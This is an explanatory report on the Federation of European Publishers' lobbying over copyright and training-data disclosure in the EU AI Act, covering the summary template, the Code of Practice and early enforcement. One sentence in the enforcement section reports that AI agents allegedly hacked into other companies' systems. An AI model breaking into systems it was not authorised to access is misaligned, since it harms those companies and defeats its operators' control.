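# The Federation of European Publishers and its copyright campaign on the EU AI Act

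## What is the Federation of European Publishers, and what did it seek in the AI Act?

The Federation of European Publishers (FEP) is an umbrella group of national book publishers' associations from 30 countries. Its Brussels office follows European legislation for them, especially on copyright. Since 2023, much of that work has concerned artificial intelligence. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them on vast amounts of text, including books, and rarely disclose which works they used. While legislators were drafting the AI Act, the European Union's June 2024 regulation on AI, the federation pressed for a rule that would let publishers find out whether a developer had used their books.

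### The federation and its members

Associations from Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands founded the Federation of European Publishers as the Groupement des éditeurs de livres de la Communauté, a group of book publishers in what was then the European Community. The federation's *About FEP* page gives the date as 19 January 1967. As the Community grew, British, Danish and Irish publishers joined in 1973, Greek publishers in 1981, and Spanish and Portuguese publishers in 1986. The federation took its present name in 1990 and drafted new statutes in 1996 so that associations from central and eastern Europe could join.

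The Federation of European Publishers had 29 member associations in early 2024 and has 31 now, after associations from Montenegro and Cyprus joined in 2024 and 2025. The members come from 30 countries, because Belgium has two associations, one for each of its main languages. Some are from outside the EU, including the associations of Norway, Iceland and Serbia, and Britain's Publishers Association, which remained a member after Brexit. The federation says it represents publishers of books, learned journals and educational materials in all formats. According to its own survey, European book publishers had sales of about €23.9 billion in 2022 and issued some 575,000 new titles, and the whole book trade, from authors to bookshops, employed more than half a million people full-time.

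The federation's presidents serve two-year terms. Ricardo Franco Levi, who also headed the Italian publishers' association, was president while the EU negotiated the AI Act. Sonia Draga, a publisher from Katowice, succeeded him in November 2024. The Federation of European Publishers' *FEP elects Polish publisher Sonia Draga, its first woman President* (2024) also announced that the new vice-president, Phaedon Kidoniatis, would automatically succeed her in 2026. According to ProtoThema's *Ο Φαίδων Κυδωνιάτης νέος Πρόεδρος της Ομοσπονδίας Ευρωπαίων Εκδοτών* (2026), the general assembly of 4 and 5 November 2026 made Kidoniatis, of the Greek house Eurasia Publications, president for 2026 to 2028. The members had settled the succession two years earlier, so the change of president does not indicate a change in policy. The Brussels staff handle day-to-day work. They include a director, a deputy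 director and a legal adviser, Quentin Deschandelliers, who is listed as the contact on several of the federation's AI statements.

### Copyright, text and data mining, and the AI Act

Copyright gives a rightsholder, such as an author or a publisher, exclusive rights over a work. Nobody else may copy it, or use it in certain other ways, unless the rightsholder agrees or the law makes an exception. Language model developers do a great deal of copying when they collect, store and clean texts and train models on them. Quintais (2025), in *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act*, points out that scraping and training often involve reproduction in the copyright sense. A developer working in the EU therefore needs either permission or an exception.

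The EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market includes exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analyzing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 allows mining for scientific research, but only by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions such as libraries. Article 4 allows anyone to mine for any purpose, including commercial AI development.

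Article 4 applies only if the miner has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not reserved the right. A publisher makes that reservation, usually called the opt-out, in machine-readable form when the work is publicly available online, for instance in metadata or a website's terms and conditions. It can also exclude mining by contract. Neither step affects research under Article 3, which also requires lawful access. Quintais considers it mostly settled that the definition of mining covers training AI models, although some scholars dispute this and it remains open whether the definition covers all the copying that training involves.

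The legal position of a book therefore depends on how the developer obtained it. If training counts as mining, Article 4 allows developers to copy a text that anyone may read online and for which nobody has reserved the right. It is hard to see how downloading a copy from a pirate site could amount to lawful access, which Article 4 requires. In its statements, the federation tends to call the whole practice illegal without distinguishing between the two cases, but the charge is much stronger for pirated books than for texts on the open web.

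The directive also gave publishers no way to find out whether a developer had lawful access to their works or had obeyed an opt-out, since both depended on what happened inside the company. The AI Act addresses this gap through duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include large language models. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers.

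Three of the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law and guide their interpretation, fill this out:

- Recital 105 connects the Act to the directive. Where a rightsholder has opted out, a provider that wants to mine the work needs authorisation.
- Recital 106 extends the copyright policy to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage by training under laxer rules abroad.
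- Recital 107 concerns the summary. It should help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest to exercise their rights, but it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. The recital's example is a list of the main data collections, with a narrative explanation of the other sources.

These duties apply to model providers, so they miss some of the people who gather the data. Quintais gives the example of LAION, a German non-profit whose datasets commercial developers have used. A photographer, Kneschke, sued LAION over the use of one of his pictures. In September 2024 the Hamburg District Court ruled for LAION, treating it as a research organisation under the German version of Article 3. Quintais observes that the Act does not cover data mining by such an organisation unless it also provides models. A work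 can therefore pass from a research dataset, where an opt-out has no effect, into a commercial product.

### Why AI became a priority for book publishers

The federation's members adopted a position on AI at their general assembly in Paris on 15 June 2023, a date also reported in Huijzer (2023), *Federatie Europese Uitgevers publiceert paper over gebruik AI*. According to the summary in the Federation of European Publishers' *FEP position paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, publishers expected AI to improve production and distribution in the book trade, but insisted that developers enjoy no exemption from copyright and guarantee the transparency of their training datasets. Levi, the federation's president, was partly worried about market power at the time. In remarks carried by America Reads Spanish's *Artificial intelligence*, the president recalled that publishing had already come through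 the digital revolution and the rise of online retail, and warned against economic and technological models that would marginalise publishers to the advantage of large digital groups.

Piracy made the matter urgent. Creamer reported in *‘The potential to undermine democracy’* that, in autumn 2023, publishing groups were reacting to research that found developers had trained AI models on pirated works by authors such as Zadie Smith and Stephen King. This is about the worst case for a publisher, because an opt-out does not stop a developer who takes the book from a pirate library and never visits the publisher's website.

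The federation has since gone further, arguing that American court cases had shown that developers consider books the most important training data and that they chose illegal sources over publishers. It made this argument in *Creative sectors need less good sentiments and more enforcement against generative AI*, a release on a later, non-legislative report of the European Parliament.

Considerable evidence supports the federation's claim about sources. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors in California, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Alsup held that training on books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.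 *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, also concerned books from pirate libraries, but the judge ruled for Meta on the evidence before the court. The federation's sentence is slightly too simple, however, because Anthropic later bought print books in bulk and scanned them.

The claim about importance is harder to support as worded. Developers plainly valued books, which offer long stretches of edited prose, since companies collected millions of them. But neither ruling depends on a finding that books matter more than web pages, computer code and every other kind of data, so the claim that they matter most is best read as the federation's own view.

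Publishers objected to the models' output too. The Federation of European Publishers complains of "fake books", AI-generated texts sold through online shops without any indication of their origin. It says they have overtaken that market but gives no figures. Publishers could also make money from licensing. A publisher that knows a developer has used its books can sue or offer a licence, and the federation has regularly mentioned enforcement and licensing together. Both depend on disclosure, which helps to explain why the federation put so much of its effort into that one demand.

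### The negotiations of 2023

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and its draft contained no copyright duties for developers of generative models. Parliament added them in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, which would have required providers of these models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of copyrighted training data. The text then went into trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission settle the final wording of a law. Outside groups cannot take part, so they lobby through public statements and private meetings, and only the statements leave a record.

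The Federation of European Publishers' *Book publishers welcome the adoption of the AI Act* called Parliament's vote a positive first step but objected that the text's requirement of "a mere 'detailed summary'" would not allow rightsholders to protect their rights. It complained that generative AI was a black box and that a publisher could not tell whether a developer had used its works, even after opting out. Levi wanted developers to grant access to "the detailed list of books and articles they used for training" and to information about where they had collected them.

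The second half of that demand matters because a publisher who learned only that its novel was in the training set would still not know whether it had a case. Under Article 4, mining the same novel may be lawful or unlawful depending on where the copy came from. Levi also spoke of preventing "data laundering". The release does not define the term, but the LAION case suggests it might mean that material changes hands between its collection and its commercial use, and its origin gets lost.

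The federation took up the subject again at the Frankfurt Book Fair in October 2023, when it signed a joint text, *The EU must act now*, with the European Writers' Council, whose member organisations represent some 220,000 writers and translators, and the European and International Booksellers Federation. (Creamer dates publication to the Wednesday on which the fair opened, 18 October; the law firm Akin Gump's *Writers Plead for Transparency Obligations on Generative AI* (2023) gives the 19th.) The joint text carried some weight because authors and publishers do not always agree about who should be paid for what.

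The three groups asked for obligations "allowing a rightsholder to assess whether their work was used". This demand was more flexible than Levi's list because it specified what a rightsholder must be able to find out but left the form of disclosure open. A searchable database, for example, would do as well as a published catalogue. The groups were also more favourable to Parliament, now calling its detailed summary a good first step. They addressed their appeal to the member states and the Commission.

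They argued that compliance would be easy because the obligations were technologically simple and developers already collected and organised the necessary data. They offered no evidence, and how far the claim holds depends on the material. A collection of e-books usually comes with titles and authors attached, so a developer that has downloaded one could presumably say what is in it. This is harder for a crawl of billions of web pages. The pages may contain extracts from books, or whole chapters posted without permission, and there may be nothing in the file to identify the work or its owner. The claim is therefore most plausible for complete books, which publishers cared about most.

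The statement's other argument, that secrecy about training data endangers democracy, is weaker. The three groups argued that generative models make it easier to mass-produce misleading content and that only transparency about training data can ensure the quality of outputs. Knowing a model's sources might help outsiders judge its biases, but a model trained on a fully licensed and fully published list of books could still produce any amount of misleading text, so the case for disclosure rests on copyright.

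Some fifteen European organisations representing journalists, literary translators, scriptwriters and songwriters made a different appeal on 23 November 2023, according to Mangin in *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*. Mangin does not connect the publishers' federation with it. The groups wanted those deploying AI systems to prove that training had complied with intellectual property and personal data law, which would have shifted the burden of proof away from the rightsholder. The federation's requests in 2023 were about access to information, and a publisher who obtained it would still have had to bring and prove a claim. The groups also wanted strict record-keeping and visible or audible labels on AI-generated content.

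### What the federation obtained

The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, but the member states still had to approve it, and their approval was not certain. In November, France, Germany and Italy had argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the most general models. On 1 February 2024 a coalition of more than two hundred creative and media organisations urged the governments to approve the text, according to EANA (2024), the alliance of European news agencies, which co-signed the appeal. CEPIC's *EU AI ACT Statement* (2024) lists the federation among the signatories. The coalition had limited enthusiasm for the text. The European Publishers Council's version, *Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders on the AI Act* (2024), describes the new obligations as "a minimum basis" for getting rights respected and for licensing works to AI developers.

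The governments' ambassadors in Brussels, whose committee is known as COREPER, approved the Act the next day. The Federation of European Publishers welcomed the vote in its *FEP Statement on the COREPER adoption of the AI Act* and called the transparency duty essential for publishers to enforce their rights and "ensure that their works have not been used illegally".

This was a generous reading, because Parliament proposed a summary in June 2023, the federation replied that a summary would not be enough, and the final Act requires a summary. The duty did become broader. It covers all training content, not only material under copyright, which avoids disputes over which texts are protected. But it did not become more precise. Under recital 107, a provider may list its main data collections and describe the rest in prose. If a listed collection has a public catalogue, a publisher can look up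 its titles there. If the provider says only that it used text from the public web or a private archive that outsiders cannot inspect, the publisher learns nothing new about whether a given book was used.

The federation did better on the purpose of the Act's disclosure rule than on its content. Botero's *The EU AI copyright playbook* describes the rule as intended to empower rightsholders to exercise their rights, and recital 107 supports this. Publishers could therefore cite the recital when arguing about how much detail is sufficient. But it also protects trade secrets and puts breadth ahead of technical detail, which helped developers argue the other side. The rule on training outside Europe was a clearer gain, because many of the leading developers are American.

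The Federation of European Publishers most likely welcomed a text that fell short of its demand because the alternative in early 2024 was no binding duty at all, and because the Act left the decisive question to a template that did not yet exist. When Parliament approved the Act on 13 March, the federation's *Europe becomes a model for the rest of the world* (2024) combined congratulations with a demand for a place in the talks on implementation. It argued that AI companies could not be left to write the official recommendations alone, and that the information they published about training data "must really help rightsholders and fit our needs".

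## What must developers disclose about training data, and why do publishers call it too little?

The AI Act requires a summary of training content but left its form to the AI Office. The office's public consultation, held from 30 July to 18 September 2024, received more than 430 responses. On 29 October, the Federation of European Publishers and 23 other organisations of creators and rightsholders wrote to the European Parliament, the incoming Commission and the member states asking for a "meaningful implementation" of the Act. According to FEP's *Cultural Creators Industries call on meaningful implementation of the AI Act*, the EU had given itself the tools to end the illegal practices of generative AI's early years and must not now make those tools easy for developers to get around.

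The European AI Office outlined its approach on 17 January 2025 to the copyright working group for the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for model providers. Its slides, *Template for summary of training data* (2025), repeated the recital's preference for a summary that is comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in *How to train your GPAI model* that the template might look like an administrative formality but would be a key point of dispute between developers and rightsholders. The AI Office then received comments from 111 stakeholders.

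Creative industries campaigned against the draft under the slogan "Stay True to the Act, Stay True to Culture". On 20 May 2025, two members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, hosted a meeting for the campaign, where two publishers spoke for the federation. Publishers Weekly reported their remarks. Anne-Sylvie Bameule, managing director of the French house Actes Sud, said the Commission's "fake AI transparency" would let AI companies "keep stealing millions of books in full impunity". Jesús Badenes del Río, chief executive of Planeta's book business in Spain, saw no conflict between enforcing copyright and developing AI, but wanted "strong and full transparency requirements about all works used".

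In 2023 the federation's president had asked for a full list of works. A summary with little detail leaves the publisher with less evidence, but it does not make an unlawful copy lawful, so Bameule's charge of impunity went too far.

### What the template requires

The European Commission published the final template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline", to which providers may add. The template begins with general information, including the types of content and a rough size. Providers place the size of their text data in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They then describe their data by source, and the required detail varies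 by source.

| Source of the data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets, free to download | Name of and link to each "large" dataset; a general description of the others |
| Datasets licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any licences, and for which media (text, image, audio, video) |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
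| Web content scraped by the provider or on its behalf | Crawler names, purpose and behaviour; dates of collection; types of content and website; a list of the top domains |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with its models or data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data (the output of AI models) | The media, and information about the models that generated it |
| Other sources, such as print material it has scanned | A narrative description |

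A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data the provider trained on in the same medium. Scanned print books, such as those Anthropic bought in bulk, would fall in the last row, where a sentence or two may be enough. The last part of the template covers the provider's measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content.

For scraped content, the provider must list the top 10% of all domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The list gives domain names, such as "example.com", but not individual pages. It also leaves out web content that a third party collected and published. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a provider that uses it does not have to list the domains inside it.

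The Commission recommends that providers answer rightsholders who ask about a domain missing from the list, but providers may refuse and have no deadline. The recommendation covers works that rightsholders "have made available on specific internet domains", which describes a publisher's own website but hardly describes a pirate site.

The protection of trade secrets explains much of this unevenness. The Commission asks little about licensed data because the rightsholders already know about their contracts, and it lets providers leave private datasets unnamed if the public does not know of them. Providers also do not have to reveal the exact mix of their sources.

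Providers must publish a training data summary on release for any model that entered the EU market on or after 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and they may omit information that is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, as long as they give reasons. Older models include those at issue in the American cases over pirated books.

### What a publisher can learn about one novel

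Suppose a publisher has issued a novel 130,000 tokens long (all the numbers in this example are invented). The full text is available in a free edition on the publisher's website, on a pirate site, and in a public dataset of 200,000 books of similar length. A large developer trains a model on content it scraped from two million domains and on public text datasets totalling 5 trillion tokens, including the book dataset.

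The developer must list 200,000 domains. The publisher's small website ranks 900,000th, so it is not listed. The publisher cannot infer from this that the developer did not scrape the site, because 1.8 million domains are missing from the list. The publisher can search its server logs for the crawler names in the summary. A recorded visit would show that the developer had access to the novel, but not that the text ended up in the training data. The publisher can also ask the developer, but the developer does not have to reply.

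The pirate site holds thousands of complete books and ranks 3,000th, so it is on the list. This is valuable to the publisher because it shows that the developer trained on material from a site where the novel was available illegally. But the summary does not identify which books the developer took from the site. If the developer had been a small firm, the list would have stopped at 1,000 domains and omitted the pirate site.

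The dataset of books contains 26 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the public text. This is below the 3% threshold of 150 billion tokens, so the developer may say only that it used a collection of fiction and non-fiction, without naming the dataset. The developer would have to name it only if it contained more than 1.1 million such books. If it were named, the publisher could download it and find the novel, but would still not know whether the developer had filtered the novel out before training.

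None of the three entries proves that the developer used this novel. The size thresholds are also a particular problem for book publishers, because books take up little space compared with the web. A collection can contain a large share of a country's literature and still fall below the size at which developers must name it.

### The objections and the Commission's defence

News publishers and journalists made much the same criticisms of the template as book publishers had made of the draft. The news publishers' group News Media Europe called it a "smokescreen" and wanted developers to disclose every scraped domain, separate licensed datasets from unlicensed ones, and answer rightsholders' requests by a deadline or face penalties. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* also criticised the 10% rule. A broad coalition of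 rightsholders, including the publishers' federation, rejected the template in a joint statement on 30 July 2025.

The disclosure template contains no general exemption for trade secrets that a provider can claim. The Commission took account of secrecy when it decided what to ask, and providers must answer the questions that remain. It is therefore misleading for News Media Europe and the journalists' federation to say that companies can escape disclosure by invoking trade secrets. The complaint that the template requires too little is better founded.

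The Commission's main defence is that the Act requires a summary, and that details of individual works would go beyond one. The notice also refers rightsholders to the courts, in particular to Article 8 of the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. That article allows a court to order disclosure about the origin of infringing goods or services, but only once infringement proceedings have begun. It therefore does little to help a publisher who wants the information to decide whether to sue. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, took the Commission's side and warned against misusing the template to demand "overly detailed information".

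Before the AI Office presented its draft, Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024) had already proposed a more demanding reading of the same recital in *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, an expert report for the French culture ministry. They argued that "comprehensive" refers to the content and that the limit on technical detail protects only the methods. In their comparison, a developer can publish the list of ingredients without giving away the recipe, so it may keep secret how it filters text or splits it into tokens.

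Their proposed template would require more detail where the legal risk is greater. General information would be enough for works in the public domain or under free licences. For other material, the provider would state the legal basis for collecting it and give unique identifiers where they exist. For anything harvested from the web, the provider would give the full addresses and the harvesting dates. The summary would also name a contact point for rightsholders. In the invented example, the address could lead the publisher to the novel's page on the pirate site, and an ISBN might identify the copy in the dataset.

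The wording of recital 107 favours the Commission, because the recital's example of a summary is far less detailed than a list of every web address. But the recital does not require cut-offs of 10% for domains or 3% for datasets. The Commission could have set both lower and still called the result a summary.

The French proposal also faces practical objections. Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, points out that information about individual items is often wrong or missing, especially in scraped data, and that supplying it could be costly enough to drive out smaller developers. Bensamoun and colleagues accepted that their summary might include works the developer had later filtered out, and that the developer would then have to show this. But developers used to disclose more than they do now. Buick recalls that OpenAI named the main sources for GPT-3 in 2020, including two datasets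 of books, but for GPT-4 mentioned only publicly available and licensed data.

Buick argues that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, because it only helps rightsholders enforce existing law. In the EU that law is the Article 4 exception with its opt-out, which Buick considers flawed. If the summary in the example had listed the publisher's website, and the publisher had not opted out, the developer could reply that Article 4 allowed the copying. Buick's argument seems right for texts on the open web. It applies less to pirated books, where a publisher's main difficulty is proving what the developer copied and from where, which better disclosure would make easier.

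Open Future, a digital policy organisation rather than a rightsholder group, also criticised the template. It had drafted its own proposal, and wrote in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had adopted much of the proposal's framework but required less detail, for instance by replacing exact dataset sizes with broad ranges.

The Commission has since made a partial concession. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, a reply to a resolution of March 2026, it defends the template as a "clear and uniform framework". But it also promises to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need for licensing and enforcement, which implies that the summaries do not already provide it.

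### The summaries published so far

At first most developers did not publish summaries of their training data. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future complained in December 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major new models in the EU without meaningful summaries. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found five documents to assess in January 2026, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One was a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 that may not have been meant as a summary. Where it should have stated whether Microsoft trained the model on public data, it contained only a statement that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information.

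Publication picked up as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which took part in that study, had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, with summaries apparently missing for another 46 models. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Small developers with open models do best, such as the French company Pleias, which received an A+ for both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. A low grade does not mean that a developer has breached the Act, because the lab's method treats the template's optional fields as mandatory.

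Some of the gaps, however, are in mandatory fields. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. If that is still so, the argument over 10% makes no practical difference yet, and the publisher in the example would not find even the pirate site listed. Most providers also mentioned datasets such as Common Crawl without saying which version they had used, so nobody can check what the data included. Finding a summary also takes effort because there is no central registry, as Maynard notes in *EU AI Act Training Transparency*.

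One of the better summaries shows how little even a cooperative developer must disclose about books. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, a family of open models trained on about 17 trillion tokens of text. It names and links the main datasets, most of them made from web pages. Books appear only indirectly: two of the audio datasets draw on audiobooks, and a collection of educational and scientific PDF files could well contain textbooks or chapters. The summary gives no titles, authors or publishers. According to the summary, the institute has no licences from rightsholders and used no private datasets. The institute also ticked "yes" for crawlers but left out their names and the list of domains.

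A publisher can still learn more about Apertus than about most models, because the institute makes its training data openly available and anyone with the technical skill can search it for a title. According to the summary, the institute removed websites that had opted out by January 2025, even from material crawled as early as 2013.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can see from the summary itself if the list of domains is missing, but it does not check whether a provider used a particular work, so a publisher cannot ask it to settle whether a novel was in the training data.

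Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU had asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said these requests went to developers that had not published a summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still does not answer.

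None of these early steps is a finding against a provider. The Commission may soon open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations would concern AI agents that hacked into other companies' systems, not training summaries.

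## Why did the federation oppose the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice?

The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to meet the AI Act's other copyright duty, to have a policy for complying with copyright law. In joint statements with other rightsholders' groups, the Federation of European Publishers made two main objections to drafts of the code's copyright chapter. The drafts called for "reasonable efforts" from developers where copyright law sets firm conditions, and the only opt-out method they required developers always to obey was robots.txt, which suits books poorly. The final text strengthened several commitments, but the federation and its allies rejected it too.

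### How the Code came about and what signing brings

Independent experts wrote the Code for the AI Office. There were 13 of them, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). Two law professors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, led the work on copyright. About 1,000 stakeholders commented on three drafts, according to the European Commission (2025). The second draft appeared in December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. The experts missed the Act's deadline of 2 May and published the final text on 10 July. Slaughter and May attributed the delay partly to the copyright terms, which made both developers and the creative industries uncomfortable.

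Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it. According to the European Commission, this means less administrative work and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing does not protect a developer from a copyright claim. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice Published* quotes the chapter's preamble on this point and notes that rightsholders who suspect infringement must still go to court.

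Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Meta refused, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and TechInformed reported that it criticised the rest of the code as "overreach". The first list contained no Chinese developers. Companies that did not sign the copyright chapter still need a copyright policy, and the AI Office supervises them too.

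### The five measures and how they changed

The final version of the copyright chapter has five measures. The third draft had a sixth, on data that the developer had not crawled itself. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* and COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* describe most of the changes.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
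|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Adopt a policy and inform the public about it | Adopt a policy; publishing a summary is optional | As in the third draft |
| Lawful access when crawling | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to have lawful access | Do not bypass paywalls; make reasonable efforts to avoid recognised pirate domains | Do not bypass paywalls; exclude sites that courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers |
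| Opt-outs | Obey robots.txt; make best efforts with other methods | As in the second draft, but with weaker duties to disclose how the developer complies | Obey robots.txt and other methods that are formal standards, or widely adopted and generally agreed |
| Infringing outputs | Prevent outputs too similar to training content | Make reasonable efforts against memorisation that repeatedly leads to infringing outputs | Adopt proportionate technical safeguards against infringing reproduction |
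| Complaints | Accept complaints about unauthorised use in training | Accept complaints about breaches of the copyright section only | Same scope, but act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time |
| Data from third parties | Make reasonable efforts to check copyright compliance | Make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt | No measure |

### The statements of January and March 2025

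In January 2025 the Federation of European Publishers and 15 other organisations, including newspaper publishers, film producers and record companies, criticised the second draft of the Code in a letter to Commissioner Virkkunen, published by the magazine publishers' association EMMA. They objected above all to the words "reasonable and proportionate efforts", because a developer that tries to get lawful access to a work and fails cannot rely on the copyright directive's exception for text and data mining. The law firm Slaughter and May made a similar point about the "best efforts" on opt-outs in the third draft. The directive's rule on opt-outs is absolute, so a developer that trained in the EU could keep its promises under the Code and still infringe copyright.

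The coalition was therefore right that the draft required less than the law does. Its warning that developers could be "wrongly exonerated from copyright liability" was less convincing, because a voluntary code cannot change a directive. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) later included this point in its recitals. The greater danger was that the AI Office would accept mere efforts as an adequate copyright policy and have little reason to ask signatories for more.

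The letter also criticised the rules on third-party datasets, warning that developers would rely on "flimsy warranties" from compilers in countries where EU rules are hard to enforce. The third draft reduced the developer's checks to a question about robots.txt, and the experts then dropped the measure. According to COMMUNIA, the chair of the copyright group had said that all categories of stakeholders criticised it. Rightsholders had called it too weak.

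This loss matters more for books than for most other works. In the final Code, the commitment to avoid pirate sites applies to web crawling. Downloading a ready-made archive of pirated books is arguably not web crawling, so no specific measure in the Code covers it. The final text states that copyright law still applies to material that others have scraped, but it doesn't specify any checks for developers to make.

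On 28 March 2025 a larger coalition of 39 organisations responded to the third draft. The Federation of European Publishers again signed, alongside groups for journalists, actors, musicians and translators. Newspapers quoted a sentence from European Visual Artists' *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025): "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft." The coalition complained that the draft excluded only "a narrow and incomplete set of piracy sites", no longer required developers to disclose how they handled opt-outs, and let rightsholders file complaints without obliging anyone to resolve them.

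Without a Code, developers would still have had to comply with the Act, and the Commission could have laid down common rules itself. The coalition's preference for no Code was less reckless than it sounds, though rightsholders would have given up the promises on paywalls and pirate sites without knowing what would replace them. The Commission told Meyer (2025, *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan*) that the Code was a compromise and that it would judge the final draft.

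### The final text and the rejection of July 2025

The experts accepted several of these criticisms. They turned the "reasonable efforts" to avoid pirate sites and the "best efforts" on other opt-outs into firm commitments, and obliged signatories to act on complaints. Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations that took part in the consultation, called these "notable gains for rightsholders". It also noted that signatories have to avoid a pirate site only once a court or public authority has recognised it as infringing on a commercial scale, so a new site can operate for some time before then. Publishers can complain that a signatory broke the Code, but not about every unauthorised use of a book.

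The coalition that rejected the template on 30 July 2025, which included the Federation of European Publishers, also rejected the Code and the Commission's guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover. The European Publishers Council's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders regarding the AI Act* (2025) calls the package "a missed opportunity" and says that the authorities had largely ignored rightsholders' feedback, "to the sole benefit" of AI developers. This complaint is fair about the missing measure on third-party data, but less fair about the rest of the copyright chapter, which the experts had changed on several points that the coalition had raised in March.

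### Objections from economists, industry and user groups

Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, thought the Code demanded too much. Its *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU’s artificial intelligence copyright* (2025) found the third draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright". After the final text appeared, its *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) argued that developers cannot negotiate with millions of online rightsholders, and that for many small web publishers a deal may cost more than the fee it brings in. In its view, collective licensing only passes the problem to an intermediary, which would still have to track and price each use. Bruegel would let models learn from everything legally accessible and apply copyright to their output.

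The argument about costs is strong for the open web but weaker for books, because publishers have catalogues and rights departments. A developer could obtain many titles from one company, although the publisher may first have to reach an agreement with its authors. Bruegel also overstates one provision when it says the Code instructs developers to ensure that opting out does not harm a site's place in their search engines. The Code only encourages this.

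CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, also found the final Code too strict. According to Agence Europe, it called the Code "a disproportionate burden on AI providers" and argued that signatories were worse off than companies that did not sign.

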